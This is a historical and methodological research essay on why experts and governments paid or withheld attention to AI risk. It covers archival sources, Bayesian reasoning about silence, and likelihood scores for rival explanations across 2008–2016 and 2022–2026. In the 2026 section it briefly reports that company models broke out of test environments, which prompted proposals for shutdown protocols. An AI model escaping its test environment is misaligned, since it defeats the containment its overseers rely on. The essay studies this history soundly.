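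The file contains several versions, so researchers can't tell from it which wording Masani received. *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), a file saved a day earlier, contains another draft. In the covering letter, Samuel wrote that he had found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review while disagreeing so much with Wiener. Researchers should compare the drafts with the comments in the printed edition, because the drafts are better evidence of what Samuel thought and the printed text is better evidence of what he wanted colleagues to read.

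Samuel's refutation can't be taken as the view of the whole field, since the answers to Michie's 1972 poll were divided. Other experts who played down the danger also had different reasons from his. In a press feature that included *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener, a Dr. Fano compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in irresponsible hands. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article in *Fortune*, opened with humanity's old fear that its devices might destroy it. American computer scientists could hardly have avoided the general idea by the mid-1960s, though many may never have read Wiener's argument for it.

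### From Good's talks to his 1965 article

Good recorded how his article came about in a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. He based the article on two talks, one at a conference on biological communication in Los Angeles in October 1962 and the other in the AI sessions of an electrical engineers' meeting in January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964.

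AI researchers may therefore have heard the warning two years before they could read it. But the note doesn't show that either talk included the intelligence explosion, which takes up only a small part of the article. An abstract, a set of lecture notes or a listener's letter would settle this. If the January talk included the passage, the people who attended are the ones whose reaction matters, and a list of them would be more useful than many later citations.

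Good also found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction". He wrote this about four years after *Science* printed both Wiener's article and Samuel's reply. He may have been thinking only of machines that design better machines, which was not Wiener's subject. Even so, his remark is evidence from the time that one of the best-informed people in the field didn't feel part of a discussion already under way.

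Good reportedly changed his mind about the article's opening claim, that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), James Barrat reported a 1998 autobiographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". This should count as secondhand evidence until someone checks the original, and it can't show what Good believed in 1965. Calling this a reversal may also be too strong, given his 1959 warning.

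### Collections that could decide open questions

Archives move papers and change their rules, so a researcher should confirm the locations and conditions in the table before planning a visit. The last column lists the explanation that each document would support.

| Collection | Where it is and whether it is open | A document that would change the odds | Account that gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | King's College, Cambridge, with scans online; BBC transcripts are in Caversham, near Reading | A record of the *'51 Society* panel explaining why machines would not take control | Reasoned dismissal |
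| Wiener | MIT, open to researchers | A letter from 1960 in which an AI researcher accepts the argument but thinks machines too weak for it to matter yet | Capability |
| Good | Probably Virginia Tech, where he taught from 1967; access needs checking | A refusal to join the association he proposed in 1970, with objections to the idea | Reasoned dismissal |
| Minsky | Probably MIT; access needs checking | A referee's report by him that turns down a paper on loss of control and answers its argument | Reasoned dismissal |
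| McCarthy | Stanford, largely open | A letter from the 1970s naming the advance that would make him start to worry | Capability |
| Michie | British Library, open to registered readers | Refusals from people he invited to the meetings he planned for 1974 to 1976 | Depends on the reasons given |
| Funders | The National Archives at Kew for British research councils; the Rockefeller Archive Center in New York State; older files mostly open | An official's note that the danger is real but nobody has proposed anything workable | Multiple streams |
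| Mailing lists of the 1990s | Later Extropians messages are online; the earliest are private | An early message planning how to win over scientists and officials | Epistemic communities |

The refusals to Michie look like the most promising of these, because he asked particular people and they had to answer him. A reply that machines can do only what their programmers tell them would favour reasoned dismissal, while one suggesting that he try again in twenty years would favour the capability account. A reply that mentioned only a scheduling conflict would favour neither. The first meeting took place at the Rockefeller Foundation's Villa Serbelloni, so the foundation's files may hold the other side of the correspondence.

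The private part of the Extropians list may end before 1998. A reader found that a public archive included messages from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong. For the earliest years, a researcher could ask individual subscribers for the messages they wrote, which would not require everyone's consent.

### Memoirs and famous people's papers

Memoirs are limited as evidence because the writer knows how things turned out and has reasons to leave things out. Sara Turing's *Alan M. Turing*, the biography of her son first published in 1959, illustrates the second problem. It doesn't mention his homosexuality or his engagement to a fellow codebreaker, Joan Clarke, so the absence of an event from the book isn't good evidence that it didn't happen. In the foreword to the 2012 edition, the logician Martin Davis judged that the framework she tried to fit him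 into reveals more about her than about him. The book has a chapter on his broadcasts, and a researcher should check whether it printed any of the talks, since that would have made them available to readers by 1959.

Late recollections can still point to documents. Gonçalves reports that in 2001 the philosopher Wolfe Mays recalled that Gilbert Ryle, the editor of *Mind*, had asked him to reply to Turing's 1950 article on machine intelligence, then rejected the reply as too polemical. Mays published his criticism elsewhere in 1952. His memory of Ryle's motives deserves little weight after half a century, but his account gives researchers a reason to look for a rejected manuscript and a letter from Ryle.

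A statement is more believable if it would have embarrassed its author when it was made. Selman recalled that his 2009 panel had found the warnings alarmist, and his account is more believable because, by the time he gave it, it made the panel look complacent. A researcher who recalls having worried all along deserves more suspicion.

Letters are also more likely to survive if the people who wrote or received them became famous. Strachey's letter exists in two libraries because both sender and recipient became well known. If a junior programmer in Leeds heard the same broadcast and wrote a careful refutation to a friend, that letter is probably lost. Archives therefore probably overrepresent people who took thinking machines seriously, since many of them became famous for building them, and underrepresent people who dismissed the idea and went on with other work.

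Even famous people's surviving papers can be sparse. *The Papers of Alan Mathison Turing*, a National Archives catalogue entry, says that no drafts or working papers remain from the 1930s. The folder containing Strachey's letter has only 20 letters and postcards from colleagues, spread over 17 years. Collections also grow, so a claim that an archive contains nothing on a subject should include the date of the search. For example, one typescript of the "heretical theory" was missing from the catalogues of 1977 and 1985, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/20*.

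### What silence is worth

The absence of a mention is evidence only where we would have expected one. Jones found only one review of Turing's talk, but this is weak evidence that nobody cared, because he found no reviews of the other four talks in the series. Reviewers apparently paid little attention to any of them. Jones also counted 24 BBC broadcasts on computers and related subjects between 1946 and 1956. A researcher could find out how many of those were reviewed, and then judge how surprising it is to find only one review of Turing's talk.

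Suppose someone searches an AI pioneer's letters from 1960 to 1965 and finds no mention of Wiener's article. The question is whether the pioneer never saw it or read it and rejected it, and the starting odds are even. If he never saw it, silence is certain. If he read it, the probability of silence depends on the letters:

- **Letters about salaries and equipment.** There might be a 5 per cent chance that he would mention the article, so silence has a probability of 0.95. The likelihood ratio in favour of "never saw it" is 1 divided by 0.95, or 1.05, and the probability that he never saw it rises from 50 to only 51 per cent.
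- **A long exchange about whether machines could be dangerous.** The chance of a mention might be 80 per cent, so silence has a probability of 0.2. The ratio is 5, and the probability rises to 83 per cent.
- **The same exchange, with half the letters lost.** If he would have mentioned the article in a single letter, the chance of finding it falls to 40 per cent and silence has a probability of 0.6. The ratio is 1.7, and the probability is about 63 per cent.

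Searching more collections helps less than it might seem. Ten collections of letters about salaries and equipment, none of which mention the article, would together give a ratio of about 1.7, no better than the one damaged exchange. They would reach that figure only if the ten people's chances of seeing the article were all linked, for instance because the question is whether anyone in their laboratory had read it.

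A researcher should write down the expected chance of a mention before opening the archive boxes, and should also look for mentions of comparable items. If the pioneer's letters discuss several other articles from *Science* that year, his silence about Wiener's means more.

### A timeline built backwards

Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* is a good place to start a search. It has 13 dated entries from 1863 to 1993, with references, and several are little known. In 1966, for instance, a writer named Cade argued that any nation able to build a superhuman machine would be driven to let it make major political decisions. In a comment under the post, Muehlhauser quotes the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi, who in 1974 discussed what he called Wiener's "slave paradox", that we want machines to be both independent and obedient. The reference list also includes a 1962 article by Good on the social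 implications of AI, which might show what he was saying in public at the time of his Los Angeles talk.

Muehlhauser's list includes only significant new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. It leaves out criticism, however important, and any warning he thought repeated an older one. It has neither Wiener's 1960 article nor Samuel's reply, although theirs was probably the most prominent exchange on the subject before the 1990s. A researcher should therefore treat each entry as a lead, look for reviews, letters to the editor and replies from the months after publication, and then find out what the author had read.

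Muehlhauser concluded that these ideas grew gradually as they "passed from mind to mind over the course of many decades". His list shows the order in which the ideas appeared, but not that later authors had encountered the earlier ideas. Three of the 13 entries are by Good, so part of the continuity is one author repeating his own ideas. Three more rest entirely on works of fiction.

Searching backwards for precursors can suggest a continuous tradition even where there was none. Suppose that people publish 1,000 speculations about machines every decade for seven decades, that each has a 1 in 250 chance of resembling today's worries about AI risk, and that none of the writers has read any of the others. There is about an 88 per cent chance that every decade will contain at least one match. On average, the searcher will find 28 works to put in date order and leave out the other 6,972, which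 may have predicted leisure, unemployment or little change.

If early writing on AI risk formed a continuous tradition that everyone neglected, the delay seems to need an obstacle to explain it, such as a closed policy window or prejudice among experts. The delay needs much less explaining if there were only scattered remarks by people who mostly didn't know of each other, because an audience would have had hardly anything to take up.

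Some of the links between early works on AI risk are real. Turing's "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" names Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and the page of Wiener's article that Freethink reproduces also refers to Butler. Good and Turing worked together during the war. For each pair of works on a timeline, a researcher can record whether the later author cited the earlier one, could have known of it through a shared colleague or event, or merely wrote something similar. Only a citation should count as continuity without further evidence.

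A researcher could also build a second list by working forwards from the period. This would mean taking every article, letter and review about computers in *Science* from 1955 to 1965, classifying each one without regard to what later became famous, and counting how many authors mentioned machines escaping control and how many of those treated it as a serious problem. The list would include Wiener and Samuel, along with everyone who wrote about computers there in those years without raising the matter.

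## A worked test on 2008–2016 and 2022–2026

Nobody has yet searched most of the archives that could show why experts passed over the early warnings. But published sources give enough dates to run the whole test once on more recent events.

The two periods are useful for testing different theories. Between 2008 and 2016 the press and AI researchers changed their behaviour while governments did very little, so the multiple streams framework has hardly anything to explain. Since 2022 governments have acted, retreated and acted again, which suits that framework much better.

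Each score below is a likelihood ratio against the capability account, so a score above 1 favours the named account. The probabilities behind these ratios are guesses that hindsight has surely affected, so every ratio other than 1 is given as a range.

### The order of events, 2008–2016

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2009 | The AAAI panel meets at Asilomar and doubts that people will lose control of AI |
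| Late 2009 | Coverage of AI in *The New York Times* starts to rise sharply |
| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet, a deep neural network, wins an image-recognition contest |
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2–5 January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds a conference in Puerto Rico |
| January 2015 | The institute publishes its open letter |
| 15 January 2015 | Elon Musk gives the institute $10 million |
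| 1 July 2015 | The institute announces 37 research grants |
| 2015 or 2016 | The number of AI safety papers starts to rise |
| March 2016 | Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
| June 2016 | Six researchers publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| October 2016 | The White House report sets AI risk aside |

Given five guesses per picture, AlexNet failed to name the object in about 15 per cent of pictures, while the runner-up failed in 26 per cent. This result persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning.

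The events of January 2015 were part of a single campaign. The organisers kept journalists out of the Puerto Rico meeting so that people would speak freely, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015). The letter then received wide coverage, and the institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* lists the BBC and the *Financial Times* among the outlets. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes Musk on why he gave the money: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

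Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, likewise writes that the researchers' agreement persuaded Musk to fund the programme. On this account, attention led to the funding. But Musk had already publicly warned about AI in 2014, so the letter may only have given him a good occasion to donate.

### A looser rule for the capability account

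Under the rule suggested earlier, a system counts as an advance if it performs well on many tasks nobody built it for. AlexNet does not meet this rule because it only classified pictures. GPT-3, in 2020, was the first system to clearly meet it, so the capability account could not explain anything that happened before then.

The scores below use a looser rule, which counts any result that surprised specialists and allows two years for attention to change. AlexNet qualifies because it surprised specialists. Selman noted in his slides that nobody had predicted the success of deep learning and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. The looser rule favours the capability account, since whoever wrote it already knew that AlexNet mattered.

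### Scores for the first period

| Evidence | Epistemic communities | Reasoned dismissal | Proportional growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2009 panel plays down the warnings | 1 | 2 (1–3) | 1 |
| Press coverage of AI rises from late 2009 | 2 (0.7–3) | 2 (0.7–3) | 2 (0.7–3) |
| The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control triples | 1 | 1 | 0.17 (0.08–0.5) |
| Safety papers increase from 2015 or 2016 | 1.25 (0.7–2) | 1 | 1.5 (1–2) |
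| A connected network organises the letter and grants | 2 (1–3) | 1 | 1 |
| The panel's co-chair credits machine perception | 0.33 (0.17–0.67) | 1 | 0.33 (0.17–0.67) |
| All six multiplied | 1.7 (0.08–12) | 4 (0.7–9) | 0.17 (0.01–2) |

**The panel.** The reasoned-dismissal account leads us to expect such a panel, so it gets 0.6. The other accounts allow one but give no reason to expect it, so they get 0.3. The range goes down to 1 because the panel hardly explained its scepticism.

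**Press coverage.** Under the capability account, coverage of AI should have risen after AlexNet, and the chance of an earlier start is about 0.25. The other accounts don't imply a date for the rise, so under them an earlier start has an even chance (0.5). This is the most doubtful of the six items, because Fast and Horvitz studied only one newspaper and other studies date the rise to between 2014 and 2016. If those studies are right, the evidence slightly favours the capability account, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 (0.5 divided by 0.75).

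The tripled share of articles expressing fear has a probability of 0.6 under every account except proportional growth, which predicts no change. Its probability under proportional growth is 0.1, because film reviews and labelling errors might have produced the increase. Anyone who thinks this fairly likely could raise the 0.1 to 0.3, for a ratio of 0.5 to the other accounts' 0.6.

**Safety papers.** The two-year limit after AlexNet ended in late 2014. Papers take months to write and review, so a rise in 2015 is only slightly late, and the capability account gets 0.4. The reasoned-dismissal account also gets 0.4, since slow progress was one of the stated reasons for not worrying. The epistemic communities theory gets 0.5 because the rise came soon after the network's campaign. It doesn't score higher because most of the funded projects were due to start by September 2015, according to Kumar.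 They can't have caused the increase that Juric and colleagues found in 2015, though they may have contributed to the growth that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh date from 2016.

Proportional growth does best on this item, at 0.6. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that publication sped up after 2015 in every subfield it examined, so the number of safety papers would have grown even if nobody had become more worried.

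Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) discloses personal ties in unusual detail. The funder, which added $1,186,000 to Musk's money, reported that five applicants had worked for or been associated with Bostrom's institute, and that the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shared a house with two Open Philanthropy staff members. Dario Amodei helped Open Philanthropy review the applications, and Paul Christiano led one of the winning projects. A year later, both co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with four others.

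Such ties have a probability of 0.8 under the epistemic communities theory and 0.4 under the other accounts, because people who know each other start most new subjects. The circle was also open to outsiders, since the grant winners included the president of AAAI and one of its past presidents.

Deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the 37 projects. This could be because the people closest to the advance were the least interested in its dangers, which would count against the capability account. But Open Philanthropy suggests that strong candidates may have withdrawn because the applications were long and the sums small, so the evidence is too ambiguous to score.

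Co-chair Selman's explanation about machine perception has a probability of 0.6 under both the capability and reasoned-dismissal accounts. It still has a probability of 0.2 under each of the other two, because people often give a respectable technical reason for following their colleagues.

The multiple streams framework has no column because the White House report is the only government decision in the sequence. The framework predicts that officials will set a risk aside when nobody has offered a workable measure, and the capability account predicts the same when machines are weak, so the ratio is about 1.

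#### How easily the scores change

The next table removes the doubtful evidence in steps.

| Version | Epistemic communities | Reasoned dismissal | Proportional growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six items | 1.7 | 4 | 0.17 |
| Without press coverage | 0.8 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Also without the rise in papers | 0.7 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Also without the co-chair's explanation | 2 | 2 | 0.17 |

The rise in papers is left out because it partly shares a cause with the letter and grants, so counting both would credit the network twice. Selman's explanation is left out because he also co-wrote the panel's report, so his recollection adds less once the report is counted. Each removal is reasonable, but together they move the epistemic communities theory from slightly behind the capability account to slightly ahead of it, so the evidence from the first period doesn't settle which of the two is better. The reasoned-dismissal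 account stays ahead of the capability account in every version, but its lead depends entirely on the panel if press coverage is excluded. The proportional-growth account stays well behind in every version, mostly because of 231 mentions in one newspaper.

The definition of an advance affects the result more than any item in the table. Under the stricter rule, which excludes AlexNet, the probability of the rise in papers on the capability account falls from 0.4 to perhaps 0.1, and that of the tripled share falls from 0.6 to 0.15. Each change multiplies every rival's score relative to the capability account by four, so the epistemic communities theory would lead by about 27 to 1.

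Some other results would have been much more decisive. A sharp increase in safety papers in 2010 or 2011 would have been strong evidence against the capability account under either rule. The epistemic communities theory would have faced equally strong evidence if the increase had come in 2013, in laboratories with no ties to Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's circle.

### The order of events, 2022–2026

Kingdon published his theory in 1984 and Haas published his in 1992, so neither could have fitted his theory to the events of these years. The current wording of the rival accounts is recent enough that it could have been fitted to the events.

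| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | An open letter asks for a six-month pause; Britain publishes a white paper on AI regulation |
| 24 May 2023 | Rishi Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| October–November 2023 | Biden signs his executive order; Britain holds its summit; both countries announce safety institutes |
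| July 2024 | Labour wins the British election |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| July 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model |
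| December 2026 | Three serious bills are before Congress, and a White House deadline for outside audits approaches |

ChatGPT counts as an advance under the looser rule. Cheung (2024) notes in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* that the abilities of such models surprised even some experts.

#### Britain's change of approach

Britain's white paper of March 2023 relied on existing regulators and proposed no new law for advanced AI. By November, the government had founded a safety institute and hosted governments from around the world to discuss the dangers. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) concludes that the government changed course in response to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity.

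The dates support her account but complicate the role of experts. *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI* reproduces the government's statement that the participants in Sunak's meeting of 24 May had discussed risks up to and including "existential threats". The extinction statement appeared six days after the meeting, so it can't have introduced the government to the idea. Ministers had already acknowledged the danger of non-aligned AI in their 2021 strategy. The new approach therefore gave an old concern a much higher priority. At the summit, "rogue AI" was one of the four main subjects, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*.

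The company heads may have influenced Sunak at the meeting, since all three also signed the extinction statement. This would fit Haas's theory, but not the first written prediction for it, which fails if a minister had already given the same explanation before any contact. The remaining question is whether experts helped write the 2021 strategy.

Cheung's explanation combines several accounts. The release of new models caused the alarm, as the capability account predicts. The sense of crisis is what Kingdon would call a focusing event, and the threat to humanity is the kind of interpretation Haas's experts supply. Her study is good evidence that ideas played a part, but because it covers a single country that changed course, it can't show whether that country would have changed course without them.

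#### The retreat in Washington

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the move from experts' alarm in 2023 to new institutions by 2025 as a sign that fear of losing control drives state policy. This explanation fits 2023 much better than January 2025, when AI systems were more capable than ever and the president revoked the main federal order on AI safety.

The capability account predicts that official attention will hold steady or grow as systems improve, so it gives the retreat a probability of only about 0.2. Haas's theory does no better, because the network was larger than before and its members had posts in a government institute, which he expected to make experts' influence last. The proportional-growth account does worst, at 0.1, because politicians were talking about AI more and more. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), a study of 1.5 million speeches from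 33 national parliaments, found that attention to AI rose between 2023 and 2026.

Only the multiple streams framework gives a reason for the agenda to change at that moment, namely that a new president had taken office. It scores only 0.4 because a change of government makes a new agenda likely but doesn't determine its direction. Someone using the framework in 2024 could have explained a tightening of the rules just as easily.

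Two comparisons weaken even this success. Britain also changed its government, but *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) reported that Labour was mostly keeping the Conservatives' commitments on safety. And AI policy became more lenient in the European Union and China after 2024 without a comparable change of leadership, so a shared cause, such as economic competition, may have contributed.

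During the retreat, the missing condition was a sponsor in the White House. The framework's other conditions don't explain the retreat. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, treat policy entrepreneurs as necessary for joining the streams, but the campaigners of 2023 were still campaigning in 2025. Public opinion was not an obvious obstacle either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a July 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the extinction statement.

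Leicht wrote in early December 2024, seven weeks before Trump revoked the order. He argued that ChatGPT had opened a policy window that was too small for the measures campaigners sought. Their proposals imposed immediate costs to protect against future systems, which made opposition easy to organise. He also thought that vivid warnings about AI-designed diseases had damaged campaigners' credibility when early evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. He was right that the order was in danger, though this was fairly easy to predict a month after the election.

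This explanation resembles one by the economist Anthony Downs, which is missing from the list of accounts. Downs argued in 1972 that public alarm about a problem usually fades once people see what they would have to give up to solve it. His theory predicts a retreat under any president, so a researcher should add it to the comparison. The best test would use countries where there was alarm in 2023 but no election by 2025.

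#### Other audiences carried on

Researchers did not join the retreat. *Whose Safety?* found that safety's share of conference papers rose from 1.5 per cent in 2023 to 4.0 per cent in 2024 and 6.4 per cent in 2025. Companies also paid more attention to AI risks, though in a much broader sense. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that 9.8 per cent of the annual reports it studied mentioned a risk from AI in 2023, 30.4 per cent in 2024 and 41.2 per cent in 2025.

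All these audiences saw the same AI systems, so capabilities can't explain why one of them began paying less attention to AI risk. This supports Kingdon's separation of politics from problems, since only the federal government had just changed hands. The evidence would be stronger if the company reports had covered only loss of control instead of every kind of AI risk.

#### The return in 2026

Congress took up the subject again in 2026 under the same president and without an election, so the framework can't explain the renewed attention by a change of government. It can point to a focusing event, because companies' models broke out of test environments that year. The framework also predicts that a proposal will exist before officials want it. In March, Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, recommended protocols for shutting down models, four months before members of Congress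 introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The similarity doesn't show that anyone in Congress had read the recommendation.

The capability account predicts, without such help, that attention will return once systems become markedly more capable. It gets 0.6, against 0.4 each for the framework and Haas's theory, whose network had been active throughout. Leicht had expected further windows to open when the risks became more concrete, as both the capability account and the framework predict. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a campaigner's essay from 2026, likewise credits Fable 5 with opening "a brief window of attention". Here the window and the advance are the same event, so the timing can't favour one explanation over the other.

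A researcher could try to separate them by dating each incident precisely. At least one incident prompted a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act to propose extra rules a month after introducing the bill, so that incident can't be why the bill was introduced.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Under the capability account, every leading developer has the same reason to pause. Haas's theory predicts that pauses will begin at companies run by members of the network, and Amodei had been part of it since at least 2015. The probabilities might be 0.4 for Haas's theory and 0.2 for the other accounts.

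### Scores for the second period

| Evidence | Multiple streams | Epistemic communities | Proportional growth | Result that would have reversed the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the US act within a year of ChatGPT | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (0.3–1) | Neither government acts by the end of 2024 |
| Washington retreats in 2025 | 2 (1–4) | 1 | 0.5 (0.3–1) | The new president keeps Biden's order |
| Safety's share of papers more than quadruples from 2023 to 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 (0.07–0.33) | The share stays near 1.5 per cent |
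| Washington returns to the subject in 2026 | 0.7 (0.4–1) | 0.7 (0.4–1) | 0.5 (0.3–1) | Nothing happens until another election |
| Anthropic pauses | 1 | 2 (1–3) | 1 | Companies outside the network pause first |
| All five multiplied | 1.4 (0.4–4) | 1.4 (0.4–3) | 0.02 (0.002–0.33) | |

In the first row, every account scores 0.6 except proportional growth, which scores 0.3. More talk about AI in general would have produced some official interest in AI risk, but probably not a summit devoted to the dangers. Proportional growth scores 0.3 for the return in 2026 for the same reason. For the rise in safety's share of papers, the capability account and the epistemic communities theory each score 0.7, and proportional growth scores 0.1. The multiple streams framework makes no firm prediction about papers, so it scores 1.

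The reasoned-dismissal account has no column because all its scores are 1. If experts dismissed the risk because machines were weak, this account predicts the same events from ChatGPT onwards as the capability account does.

The multiple streams framework explains the retreat best and the capability account explains the return best, so their totals are nearly equal. Adding Britain removes the framework's small lead. The probability that Labour would keep its predecessor's commitments is about 0.8 under the capability account and about 0.6 under the framework, and this ratio of 0.75 lowers the framework's total from 1.4 to about 1. Haas's theory depends just as much on one item, Anthropic's pause. Companies are not among the four audiences, and excluding the pause lowers the theory's total to 0.7.

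The test clearly disfavours only the proportional-growth account. Even with every range set at the end most favourable to that account, it is a third as probable as the capability account.

### Causes that rose together

Between 2012 and 2016, and again after 2022, AI systems improved, more money went into safety research and more people campaigned about the danger. Burden and colleagues credit Bostrom's book and deep learning together with attracting talent and funds. Yearly figures can't divide the credit between such causes. Suppose that

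growth in safety papers = a × growth in capability + b × growth in funding

and that the papers and both causes all grow by 50 per cent a year. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 fits the data perfectly. So does setting a to 0 and b to 1, or any other pair that adds up to 1. More years of the same kind would not help, because every year repeats the same information.

The causes also affect one another. The researchers' letter attracted money in 2015, which paid for more research. *Timeline of AI safety* reports that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 as part of its spending on AI safety. OpenAI later released GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so money given out of concern for safety may have helped produce the advances that alarmed other people.

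To separate the causes, we can look for times when one changed and the others didn't. From 2005 to 2012, a network existed with modest funding, but there was no startling advance, and few AI researchers took up the subject. This suggests that a small network could not persuade them by itself, though a better-funded one might have.

The events of November 2022 provide a sharper contrast between money and capability. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the Future Fund, which had become a major funder of AI safety that year. ChatGPT appeared the same month. Attention to AI risk then grew quickly despite the lost funding, which suggests that capability rather than money caused that particular rise. The evidence would be weaker if other donors made up the loss, and nobody has published the yearly totals needed to check.

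Cryptocurrency prices could also help, because they sometimes changed the funding for reasons unrelated to AI. High prices led to several donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017. They largely explain why Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, increased his giving in 2021 to between $15 million and $20 million, much of it for AI safety. A researcher could compare organisations that relied on such donors with ones that didn't. If the first group published more after each boom, the money itself had an effect. The groups would have to be alike in other respects, because AI also advanced in both years.

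The 2015 grants may offer the cleanest comparison. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won. Open Philanthropy contributed some of the money, and thought it very unlikely that the programme would otherwise have funded the projects its contribution paid for. Teams just either side of the funding cutoff had seen the same advances and heard the same arguments, and differed mainly in whether they received a grant. Counting each team's papers on AI risk from 2016 to 2020 would show what the money added. The rejected proposals are confidential, so the Future of Life Institute would have to agree to share its records.
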